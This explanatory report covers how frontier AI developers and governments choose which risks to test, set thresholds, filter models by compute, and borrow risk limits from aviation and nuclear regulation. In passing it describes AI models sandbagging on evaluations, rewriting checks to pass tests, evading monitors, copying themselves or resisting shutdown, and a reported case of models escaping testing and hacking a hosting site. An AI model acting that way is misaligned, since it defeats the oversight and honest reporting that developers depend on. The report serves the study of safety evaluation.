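# Setting Risk Thresholds for Advanced AI and Deciding Who Evaluates It and When

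## What has to be decided when an advanced AI model is evaluated?

Companies that build advanced AI test their models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and use the results to decide how heavily to protect a model and whether to release it. Some governments run their own tests, and some write rules for the companies. The models are general-purpose, so a single one can write software, answer questions about medicine and operate a computer. "Frontier AI" usually means the general-purpose models at or near the most capable at a given time, so the label passes to new models as older ones fall behind. In this field, a developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether to use or release it.

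In older industries where failures kill people, a product often has to meet a numerical limit on how often it may fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about AI. Someone still has to decide, with less evidence than those industries have, which dangers to test a model for, what result calls for action, who does the testing and when.

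### Four decisions about one model

Heron is a hypothetical AI model in an ordinary situation. Its developer is two weeks from finishing training and hopes to sell access within two months. Early versions write good code and can handle hard biology questions.

The company's head of safety has to choose which dangers to test for. Heron might help a novice make a biological weapon, help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, give bad advice to someone in distress, or get round its developer's controls. She does not have time to test for everything with equal care, and nobody will measure a danger she leaves off her list. She also has to decide what result would change the plan. If Heron answers 70 per cent of a set of expert questions about handling viruses, the company could release it anyway, add protections first, or hold it back. She has to choose who runs the tests. Her own staff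 know Heron best, but their employer wants to sell it. An outside group has less stake in the result but usually has fewer resources. Finally, she has to decide when to test. The tests could run now, before the company's engineers start using Heron in their own work, in the week before launch, or after launch.

Her tests are evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with its protections switched on. One example is giving Heron 200 questions that a virologist would face in the lab and marking its answers against an expert's. An audit is a check against a stated standard by someone outside the team responsible, and it can cover a company's conduct as well as its model. For example, an outside firm might compare the developer's written security rules with the list of people who can actually copy Heron's files.

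Evaluators separate capability from propensity. A capability is what a model can do when skilled people try to get its best performance. For example, Heron can find an unknown flaw in a web server when given the right tools. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways. For example, when Heron is told to repair a program until it passes its checks, it rewrites the checks in one run out of twenty. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Which matters more depends on the danger. Capability is mostly the concern when a criminal uses Heron, because the criminal supplies the bad intent, but propensity matters much more when no user intends harm.

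A capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose Heron solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking exercises when the testers simply ask it to, but 45 per cent after they let it run code, allow it fifty attempts at each exercise and retrain it to stop refusing. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore gives priority to evaluations that still work when a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

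### From a score to a decision

Suppose Heron does score 70 per cent on the virus questions, and human experts average 45. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody uses Heron to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. Turning Heron's score, alarming as it sounds, into such an estimate takes several more steps, and the test provides only some of the information needed.

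*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a simple formula for harm through misuse:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt and the controls in place) × average severity of a success

Heron's score helps estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only in part, since a would-be attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and luck. Estimates of how likely an attempt is have to come from people who study terrorists and criminals, and estimates of severity from people who study epidemics.

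In a made-up example, a serious group has a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of succeeding with an unprotected Heron, and a success kills 10,000 people on average. The inherent risk, which is the risk before any protections are counted, is 0.10 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. The developer then adds a safeguard (a measure that lowers risk), in this case a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. If tests of the filter justify cutting the chance of success to 0.5 per cent, the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is 5 expected deaths a year. Under *R-BED*, whoever approves the release compares the residual risk with the limit. The framework also requires the assessor to record residual risk as an upper bound or state that no estimate is possible, and never to treat a missing number as zero.

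Suppose the company has set its limit at one expected death a year. With an estimate of 5, it does not release Heron. A second analyst agrees about everything Heron did in the tests, but thinks the chance of an attempt is 1 per cent rather than 10. Her estimate is therefore 0.5, and Heron goes on sale. The decision depends on beliefs about the world outside the test and on a limit that somebody had to choose, as well as on the test score.

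No developer has figures as precise as these. A limit can apply to the risk itself, to a level of capability, or to the amount of computation used in training, and most developers use capability because they can test for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that capability is only a proxy for risk, since it captures the possibility of harm but often neglects context, such as how many dangerous people there are and what they are trying to do. The objection seems right, but a developer who cannot estimate the chance that someone will attempt harm to within a factor of ten may have nothing better to use.

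The word "evaluation" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In AI, it means the test. In the older discipline of risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, risk *analysis* estimates likelihood and consequences, and risk *evaluation* then compares the estimate with criteria fixed beforehand. A company can therefore finish all its tests without having started risk evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, keeps the steps separate. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again.

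The score at the start of the chain may itself mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. In one study it cites, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. The study dealt with everyday advice, so it is not direct evidence about weapons or hacking, but it shows that standard tests can miss a substantial decline in a model's behaviour.

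### The life of a model

A model goes through roughly five stages, which overlap in practice. In planning, the developer decides how large a model to train and gathers and filters the data. In training, the developer first feeds the model a huge amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model for particular uses, alternating between adjustments and tests.

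Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. Heron's engineers, for instance, might use the model to write code for its successor six weeks before any customer has access. Outsiders can easily forget this stage because they know little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

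At release, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The developer then updates the model by retraining it on new material or connecting it to new tools, so six months after launch Heron may be able to do things it could not do when it was first tested.

### How each choice limits the others

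A risk threshold can't be enforced if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, however sensible the threshold looks. Suppose the head of safety decides that Heron must not raise the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic by more than one in a million. No existing test can measure that increase. Her colleagues will argue about it until launch day, and whoever wants to launch will probably win, because nobody can show that Heron has exceeded the limit.

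Measurement in turn depends on access. Suppose she hires an outside group and gives it the same chat window that customers will get. If the group asks about viruses and Heron declines to answer, the group cannot tell whether Heron lacks the knowledge or the filter hid it. A criminal who gets past the filter may be the first to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws, so a clean result from them does not prove that the risk is low. To measure capability, the group would need a version of Heron that does not refuse, along with enough time and computing power to test it thoroughly. That work has to start well before launch, so she cannot decide who tests Heron without also deciding when.

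A test after release cannot prevent the release. If Heron runs only on the company's servers, the company can still switch it off, but some harm may already have happened. If the company has published the weights, it cannot get them back, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. The date also determines what a test can measure. Until the filter exists, testers can study only the unprotected Heron, so they cannot measure how much risk remains with the filter in place.

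When to test a model also depends on the danger being tested for. A test in the weeks before launch may be early enough to address misuse of Heron by customers. By then, however, the developer has already faced weeks of risk that thieves will copy the weights or that Heron will damage the developer's own systems while writing code there.

### How these questions became public policy

Until 2023, companies mostly decided these matters themselves. That year the UK government published a paper on safety practices for frontier AI. The main idea it described is that a company assesses the risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each threshold, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are not in place.

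On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning the company's own rules for measuring and handling severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

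The promises address all four decisions, some much more firmly than others. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, limits the frameworks to "severe risks" and lets the companies determine which risks those are. It is more demanding about which results call for action. The companies must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they set them, and proceed with a model only if they judge that its residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

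The wording is looser on who tests and when. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and from their home governments "as appropriate". They must assess risks before deploying a model, but they have to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". The text does not mention internal deployment separately. A company could therefore comply while choosing its own thresholds, doing most of its own testing and judging for itself whether it had passed.

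The commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. As the summit closed, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025.

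Many of the companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define a threshold and what happens when a model reaches one. They also leave the developer's judgement largely unchecked. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no established way to verify, before a model's release, its developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

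## Which risks should be tested for, and in which models?

Heron's head of safety cannot test for every risk. To choose among them, she can start by writing risk models. A risk model, which developers often call a threat model, is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with probabilities where possible. In one of hers, a graduate with basic laboratory training asks Heron where to get a virus, follows its advice when the first cultures die, and releases the result in an airport. She can then design a test for each step.

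Analysts can identify risks by working backwards from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, or forwards from something a model can already do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), effective analysis usually combines the two, drawing on expert surveys, forecasts and exercises in which people act out a crisis. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

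### How a risk gets on the list

Developers can't test for every danger they identify, so they need criteria for choosing among them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, has five. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely, and measures it in each major release, only if it creates a risk that meets all five. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The criteria give quite different results for biological weapons and for persuasion.

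| Criterion | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | A model coaches a novice through growing and releasing a known virus | A model incites mass violence through millions of private conversations, but many people have to act on them |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Experts can mark a model's answers about laboratory work | Experiments can measure a shift in opinion, but say little about deaths |
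| Severe: the harm reaches OpenAI's scale | An epidemic could kill millions | A swayed election has no obvious value in deaths or dollars |
| Net new: nobody could do this, at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | A novice in 2021 had no patient expert to ask | Propaganda is old, but cheap conversations tailored to each voter are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or cannot undo it | Nobody can recall an epidemic | People can correct many false beliefs, but they seldom rerun elections |

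Biological weapons meet all five fairly easily. Persuasion does worst on severity and measurement, and arguably passes the fourth.

The Forum has a similar list of four features, which does not include measurability. A risk belongs in a company's safety framework if the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. The Forum sets its bar for economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, which is lower than OpenAI's.

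In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories and into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet tie to firm thresholds. OpenAI explained that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also judged that nuclear risks are likely to be of "substantially greater severity". The change was therefore made partly because a private company cannot test for these risks. That is a reasonable ground for not setting a threshold, since a threshold is useless without a test, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI still builds its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and measures how well those refusals work.

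The fourth criterion also depends on a date, because OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with whatever was already on sale, every new release might seem to add only a little risk while the total risk kept rising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

### The domains that most developers test

By mid-2025 every member of the Forum had a framework covering at least two of three broad areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. But a company could leave out one of the three. The lists have since converged on four domains. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for US law, would require developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these because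 the harm would be severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near term.

The first domain is biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of developing and using a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include practical matters such as fixing a failed laboratory process or ordering materials online. OpenAI groups chemical weapons with biological ones but prioritizes biology, where the potential harm is greater, and uses the biological results as the indicator for the whole group. The results are therefore less informative about nerve agents than the joint label suggests. Anthropic's proposal leaves out chemical weapons.

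In cybersecurity, testers check whether a model can find flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them with little human help. One concern is that an attacker with such a model could hit many hospitals or power companies at once. Another, raised by OpenAI, is that a capable hacking model that also acts on its own for long periods might break through the software restrictions and monitoring its developer relies on to manage every other risk.

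Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it could speed up the development of new models. Suppose Heron does so much of its developer's engineering that the next model takes three months to build instead of twelve. The safety team then has a quarter of the time to find out what that model can do, and the one after it may arrive even sooner. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could emerge faster than it can identify and control the risks, including the risk that people lose control of the system. Anthropic includes automated AI research because it could speed up or amplify the other three domains.

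Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The Forum describes this risk as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. In 2025 OpenAI still placed most of this risk, including a model's ability to copy itself, get resources and resist shutdown, in the research categories. The levels of ability that trigger action in each domain vary by company.

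### Why capability was no longer enough

Capability tests suit the risk of biological weapons, where the motive comes from the user, but they are not enough for loss of control, which also depends on what the model tends to do. A model that could switch off its monitors but never tries to is much safer than one that tries whenever a monitor gets in the way of its task.

Suppose Heron performs a million tasks a day inside its developer's company and tries to get round a monitor in one task out of 10,000. That makes 100 attempts a day. If one attempt in 100 works, Heron escapes monitoring about once a day. A capability test alone would measure the 1 per cent success rate, and a propensity test alone would measure the one-in-10,000 rate of attempts. Either rate could seem reassuring by itself, so the developer needs both, along with the number of tasks, to estimate how often Heron would escape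 monitoring.

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", whereas it defines nuclear and radiological risk by ability alone. If OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine safeguards and is also highly capable in a tracked domain, the case for the model's safeguards has to hold up despite that tendency.

The concern has since become much less theoretical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) found in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's safety law did not apply to the incident. A list of risks limited to criminals and terrorists would not have included it.

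Propensity is harder to test than capability, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in normal use. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would partly address this by requiring developers to tell the government when a model uses deception to subvert its controls, provided this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows materially higher risk.

### The harms left off

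OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, included persuasion among its main categories, but the 2025 version removed it. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of people who run influence operations. It also said that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, but the framework no longer ties test results on persuasion to a decision to hold back a model.

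These lists never included most slower harms, such as biased decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the gradual loss of trust in what people see and read. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the scope an organisation sets at the start determines which kinds of harm it emphasises and which people it consults. They also find that researchers' catalogues of AI risks increasingly cover harms to users and society, including those related to mental health and deepfakes.

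The best argument for testing these harms is probably that small ones add up. Suppose Heron has 200 million users, and over a year its bad advice on medicine or personal crises leads to the death of one user in 100,000. That would be 2,000 deaths. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. But Heron's 2,000 deaths would happen one at a time, in different towns and with other contributing causes, so nobody would recognize them as a single event. These numbers are invented, but small risks commonly add up this way. Standard tests may also miss the bad advice, as the study of "warm" models described earlier suggests.

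Defenders of the narrow lists reply that thresholds are the wrong tool here. A threshold has to be ready in advance because a sudden catastrophe leaves no time to react. When harm builds up over months, a developer can watch for it, change the model and watch again. A threshold also needs a number, which is hard to agree on for political persuasion. Nearly everyone agrees that a man-made epidemic would be terrible, but people in different countries and parties disagree about when persuasion becomes harmful. If Heron shifts opinions by four points on a hundred-point scale in an experiment, it is unclear whether that is too much, since a human canvasser might hope for the same effect.

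This reply is a convincing argument against blocking a release over a persuasion score, but a weaker one against testing. A developer can test for a harm without making release depend on the result, and it can hardly detect a change after release without a baseline. Some slow harms are also irreversible. OpenAI's own fifth criterion covers harms that nobody can remedy, even if they arrive gradually, so a slow, irremediable harm that met the other four criteria would belong on the list.

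### Compute as a first filter

Running full tests in four domains takes experts, money and weeks of work, and most AI models are too weak to need them. To decide which models warrant the effort, lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model or its developer comes under scrutiny.

The unit is one operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication on a chip. (Papers and laws usually write "FLOP", for floating-point operation.) Engineers can estimate the total from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations for every weight in the model and every token, a word or piece of a word, that the model processes. If Heron has 300 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is:

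6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

They can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware. Suppose the developer runs 16,000 chips for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that in practice, the total is 16,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 5.6 million, which again comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵. An inspector with the chip records could use this method to check a figure that a company had worked out from the design.

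Two developers could report the same total number of operations after doing rather different amounts of work. The formula covers only the first, longest stage of training, and a developer may use much more computation to refine the model afterwards. Operations also differ in precision, and chips work faster with less precise numbers. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the speedup at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with about twofold on earlier ones.

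The two usual compute thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, both date from 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model then on sale, at about 2 × 10²⁵. European legislators chose 10²⁵, which was low enough to include models of that class. The US government chose 10²⁶ for a reporting rule it has since revoked. That was above any model then known, so the rule would apply to the next generation. Both thresholds separated a handful of leading models from the rest, but no one had found that models become dangerous at either level.

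That may be enough for a filter, whose purpose is to decide who has to be tested. Making a developer pay for unnecessary tests of a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous model, which may then go unexamined. A filter should therefore be set well below the level where people expect trouble. Another advantage of compute over any test of ability is that the developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, so Heron's safety team could book its biologists months ahead.

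### Do the lines still work?

Compute thresholds work less well than they did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to the records. According to backslashN, the company later clarified that the figure includes the refinement stage, and that in many cases the total was considerably lower than 10²⁶.

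A filter at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of one leading developer's models in 2026. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶, and that Opus 5.5 may have as well. Kaplan's disclosure does not show how many of the models fell below 10²⁵, so a filter at that level may still have caught nearly all of them.

Estimates for other companies are much higher. Our World in Data, which publishes figures from the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, models near the frontier in the same year differed in training compute by a factor of more than nine, so compute is a poor guide to which of them is more dangerous. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest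 leading ones.

The trend looked different in March 2025, when Willison (2025) posted a note from Anthropic saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Some probably were, but developers also learned to get more out of each operation, which weakens any fixed compute threshold.

Suppose a certain level of ability, enough to give real help with a biological weapon, takes 10²⁶ operations in January 2027. Suppose also that training becomes six times more efficient each year. The same ability then takes:

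- 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in January 2028
- 2.8 × 10²⁴ in January 2029
- 4.6 × 10²³ in January 2030

If the law stayed the same, a model with that ability would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold almost immediately and below the 10²⁵ threshold after about 15 months. By 2030 it would use less than a twentieth of the lower threshold. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would still fall below the lower threshold in about 25 months.

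A government's threshold for training computation should fall or rise over time depending on which models it wants to find. To find every model that could help build a weapon, the government has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants only the leading models, it has to raise the threshold, because leading developers keep using more computation. Our World in Data estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A company that trains with 10²⁴ operations today and increases its computation at that rate will cross 10²⁵ in about 19 months, even if it remains far behind the leaders.

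The investor David Sacks made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his argument that a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, including startups. He may well be right about the number of companies, but whether that is a fault depends on what their models can do by then. Kaplan's figures suggest that a model can do a great deal with less than 10²⁶.

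### Other ways to choose models

A government could filter developers by size. Anthropic proposes combining this with a compute threshold. Its rules would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Accountants already produce these financial figures, and most startups would be exempt. But since a developer has to meet both the compute and financial tests, adding the financial test can only exempt more companies, including small ones that are careless with a dangerous model. If Heron's developer earns $80 million and spends $300 million on research, the rules would not apply to it, even though Heron's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations far exceed the compute threshold and it can answer questions about handling viruses better than most experts.

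Filtering models by capability is closer to what people care about than filtering them by compute. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models come to need less computation. But someone has to test a model's capabilities to find out whether it needs further testing. OpenAI handles this by testing in two steps. It runs cheap automated tests on every model that has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and its safety group can order slower, more expensive studies when it needs more evidence. OpenAI also applies its rules to powerful agents used only inside the company, and to existing models when a change such as publishing the weights makes the old assessment out of date. A compute threshold could miss such a change completely, because publishing weights takes no training. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that its own leaders decide the doubtful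 cases.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure between compute and capability. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text, measured here after the first stage of training and before any refinement. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects gains in efficiency during that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as one measure among several but saw two problems. It ignores everything a model learns in refinement, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own text and divides that text into tokens in its own way.

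A limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could miss substantial gains in capability. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity despite being nearly three years apart. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic figures showing that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical scores for predicting text, but rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to refine models, which brings its own safety problems. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of finished models with checks on whether a model can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new systems AI already does.

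The number of users is a good filter for a different set of harms. If one user in 100,000 is harmed, a model with 200 million users deserves attention and one with 5,000 is probably less urgent. The same filter would work badly for biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm. It would also miss every model before release. Heron, for example, has no customers while its developer's engineers are using it to write code. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably count its users.

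For the four severe domains, a low compute threshold followed by a quick capability test seems the best of these options. Developers would know early from the threshold that they have to prepare, and models that the quick test showed to be weak would not need the full set of evaluations. Regulators would still need a way to cover small models that turned out to be unexpectedly capable, such as requiring the quick test whenever a developer's own results showed a large jump. Testing for everyday harm could then depend on how many users a model has, even if it had passed every test for weapons.

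## How do nuclear power and aviation decide how much risk is too much?

Once a developer has chosen which dangers to test for, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked on that question since the 1960s, and they publish their calculations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the regulators' limits vary by industry and country. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a member of the public should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of a plant.

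### One failure in a billion hours

British officials calculated the aviation limit while they were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They could not have measured it by observing one aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, explains the calculation. The officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10 per cent of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems rather than causes such as bad weather. System faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

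At first that limit applied to all catastrophic failures added together. This proved onerous, because a manufacturer had to analyse every hazard before anyone could tell whether the total was low enough. So the officials assumed that an airliner has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 due to systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour

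A team designing the brakes could now check its own work without waiting for the autopilot team. But the inputs were rough, and nobody had counted 100 failure conditions. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply it even to electric air taxis flying over cities, although these aircraft have little in common with Concorde.

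Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. That is 90 million hours, so a failure exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in the fleet's life. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be nine. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

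Less serious failures may happen more often. Each step up in severity cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold:

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
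| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers show that a design meets the limit by combining failure rates they can measure. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and so does its backup. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion, which is well inside the limit. But suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed when the main computer does. The rate of double failure is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.005, or one in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to check the backup about every 20 hours.

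The multiplication also goes wrong if one event, such as a fire or a shared software error, can disable both computers. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for such common causes. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be.

Even aviation regulators do not assign a probability to every danger. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate how often pilots and mechanics will make mistakes, so specialists judge whether a crew would notice a problem and respond in time. The agency requires specific design features for evacuation equipment because an evacuation depends on too many factors for anyone to calculate the odds. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can limit errors by following a disciplined development process.

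### A thousandth of everyday risk

US law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors since 1954 without defining the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that early regulators knew too little to estimate how likely accidents were, so they made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection. The NRC began serious work on numerical goals after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and adopted two in 1986.

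The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two goals for limiting the risk from nuclear plants. The first is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of the site. The second is that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of death from cancer among people living within ten miles. The NRC considered these limits low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry.

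White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, works through both goals with real death rates. The NRC's figure for accidental deaths is 5 a year per 10,000 Americans, based on data from the 1970s, when about half of those deaths involved motor vehicles. The limit is therefore:

0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

That is one death a year for every 2 million people exposed to the risk. For cancer, the NRC starts from 2 deaths a year per 1,000 people and sets the limit at a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10⁻⁶.

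Because the goal is tied to everyday risk, it oddly allows reactors to be more dangerous when more people die in other accidents. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 per 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Using that rate would let a reactor be 36 per cent more dangerous. White suggests that overdoses may not belong in the comparison, since the goal refers to accidents to which people are generally exposed.

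Engineers estimate how often a reactor's core will suffer severe damage, because no inspector can check a reactor for a one-in-2-million chance of killing a neighbour. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply each event's frequency by the chance that each protection fails. For example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, its emergency generators fail one time in 1,000, and staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. That sequence would damage the core about once in 300,000 years. The engineers then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they have found.

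To turn the cancer goal into a limit on core damage, NRC staff used a detailed study of one plant, Surry in Virginia. They assumed that core damage always led to a large release of radiation, and took the worst case in the study, in which a person within ten miles had about a 4 in 1,000 chance of later dying of cancer:

(2 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁴, or one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. They derived a limit from the accidental-death goal the same way, using large releases that happen before neighbours can evacuate. The release they chose gave a nearby person about a 3 per cent chance of dying, so the limit was (5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 0.03, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. They rounded that down to 10⁻⁵, or one early release per 100,000 years.

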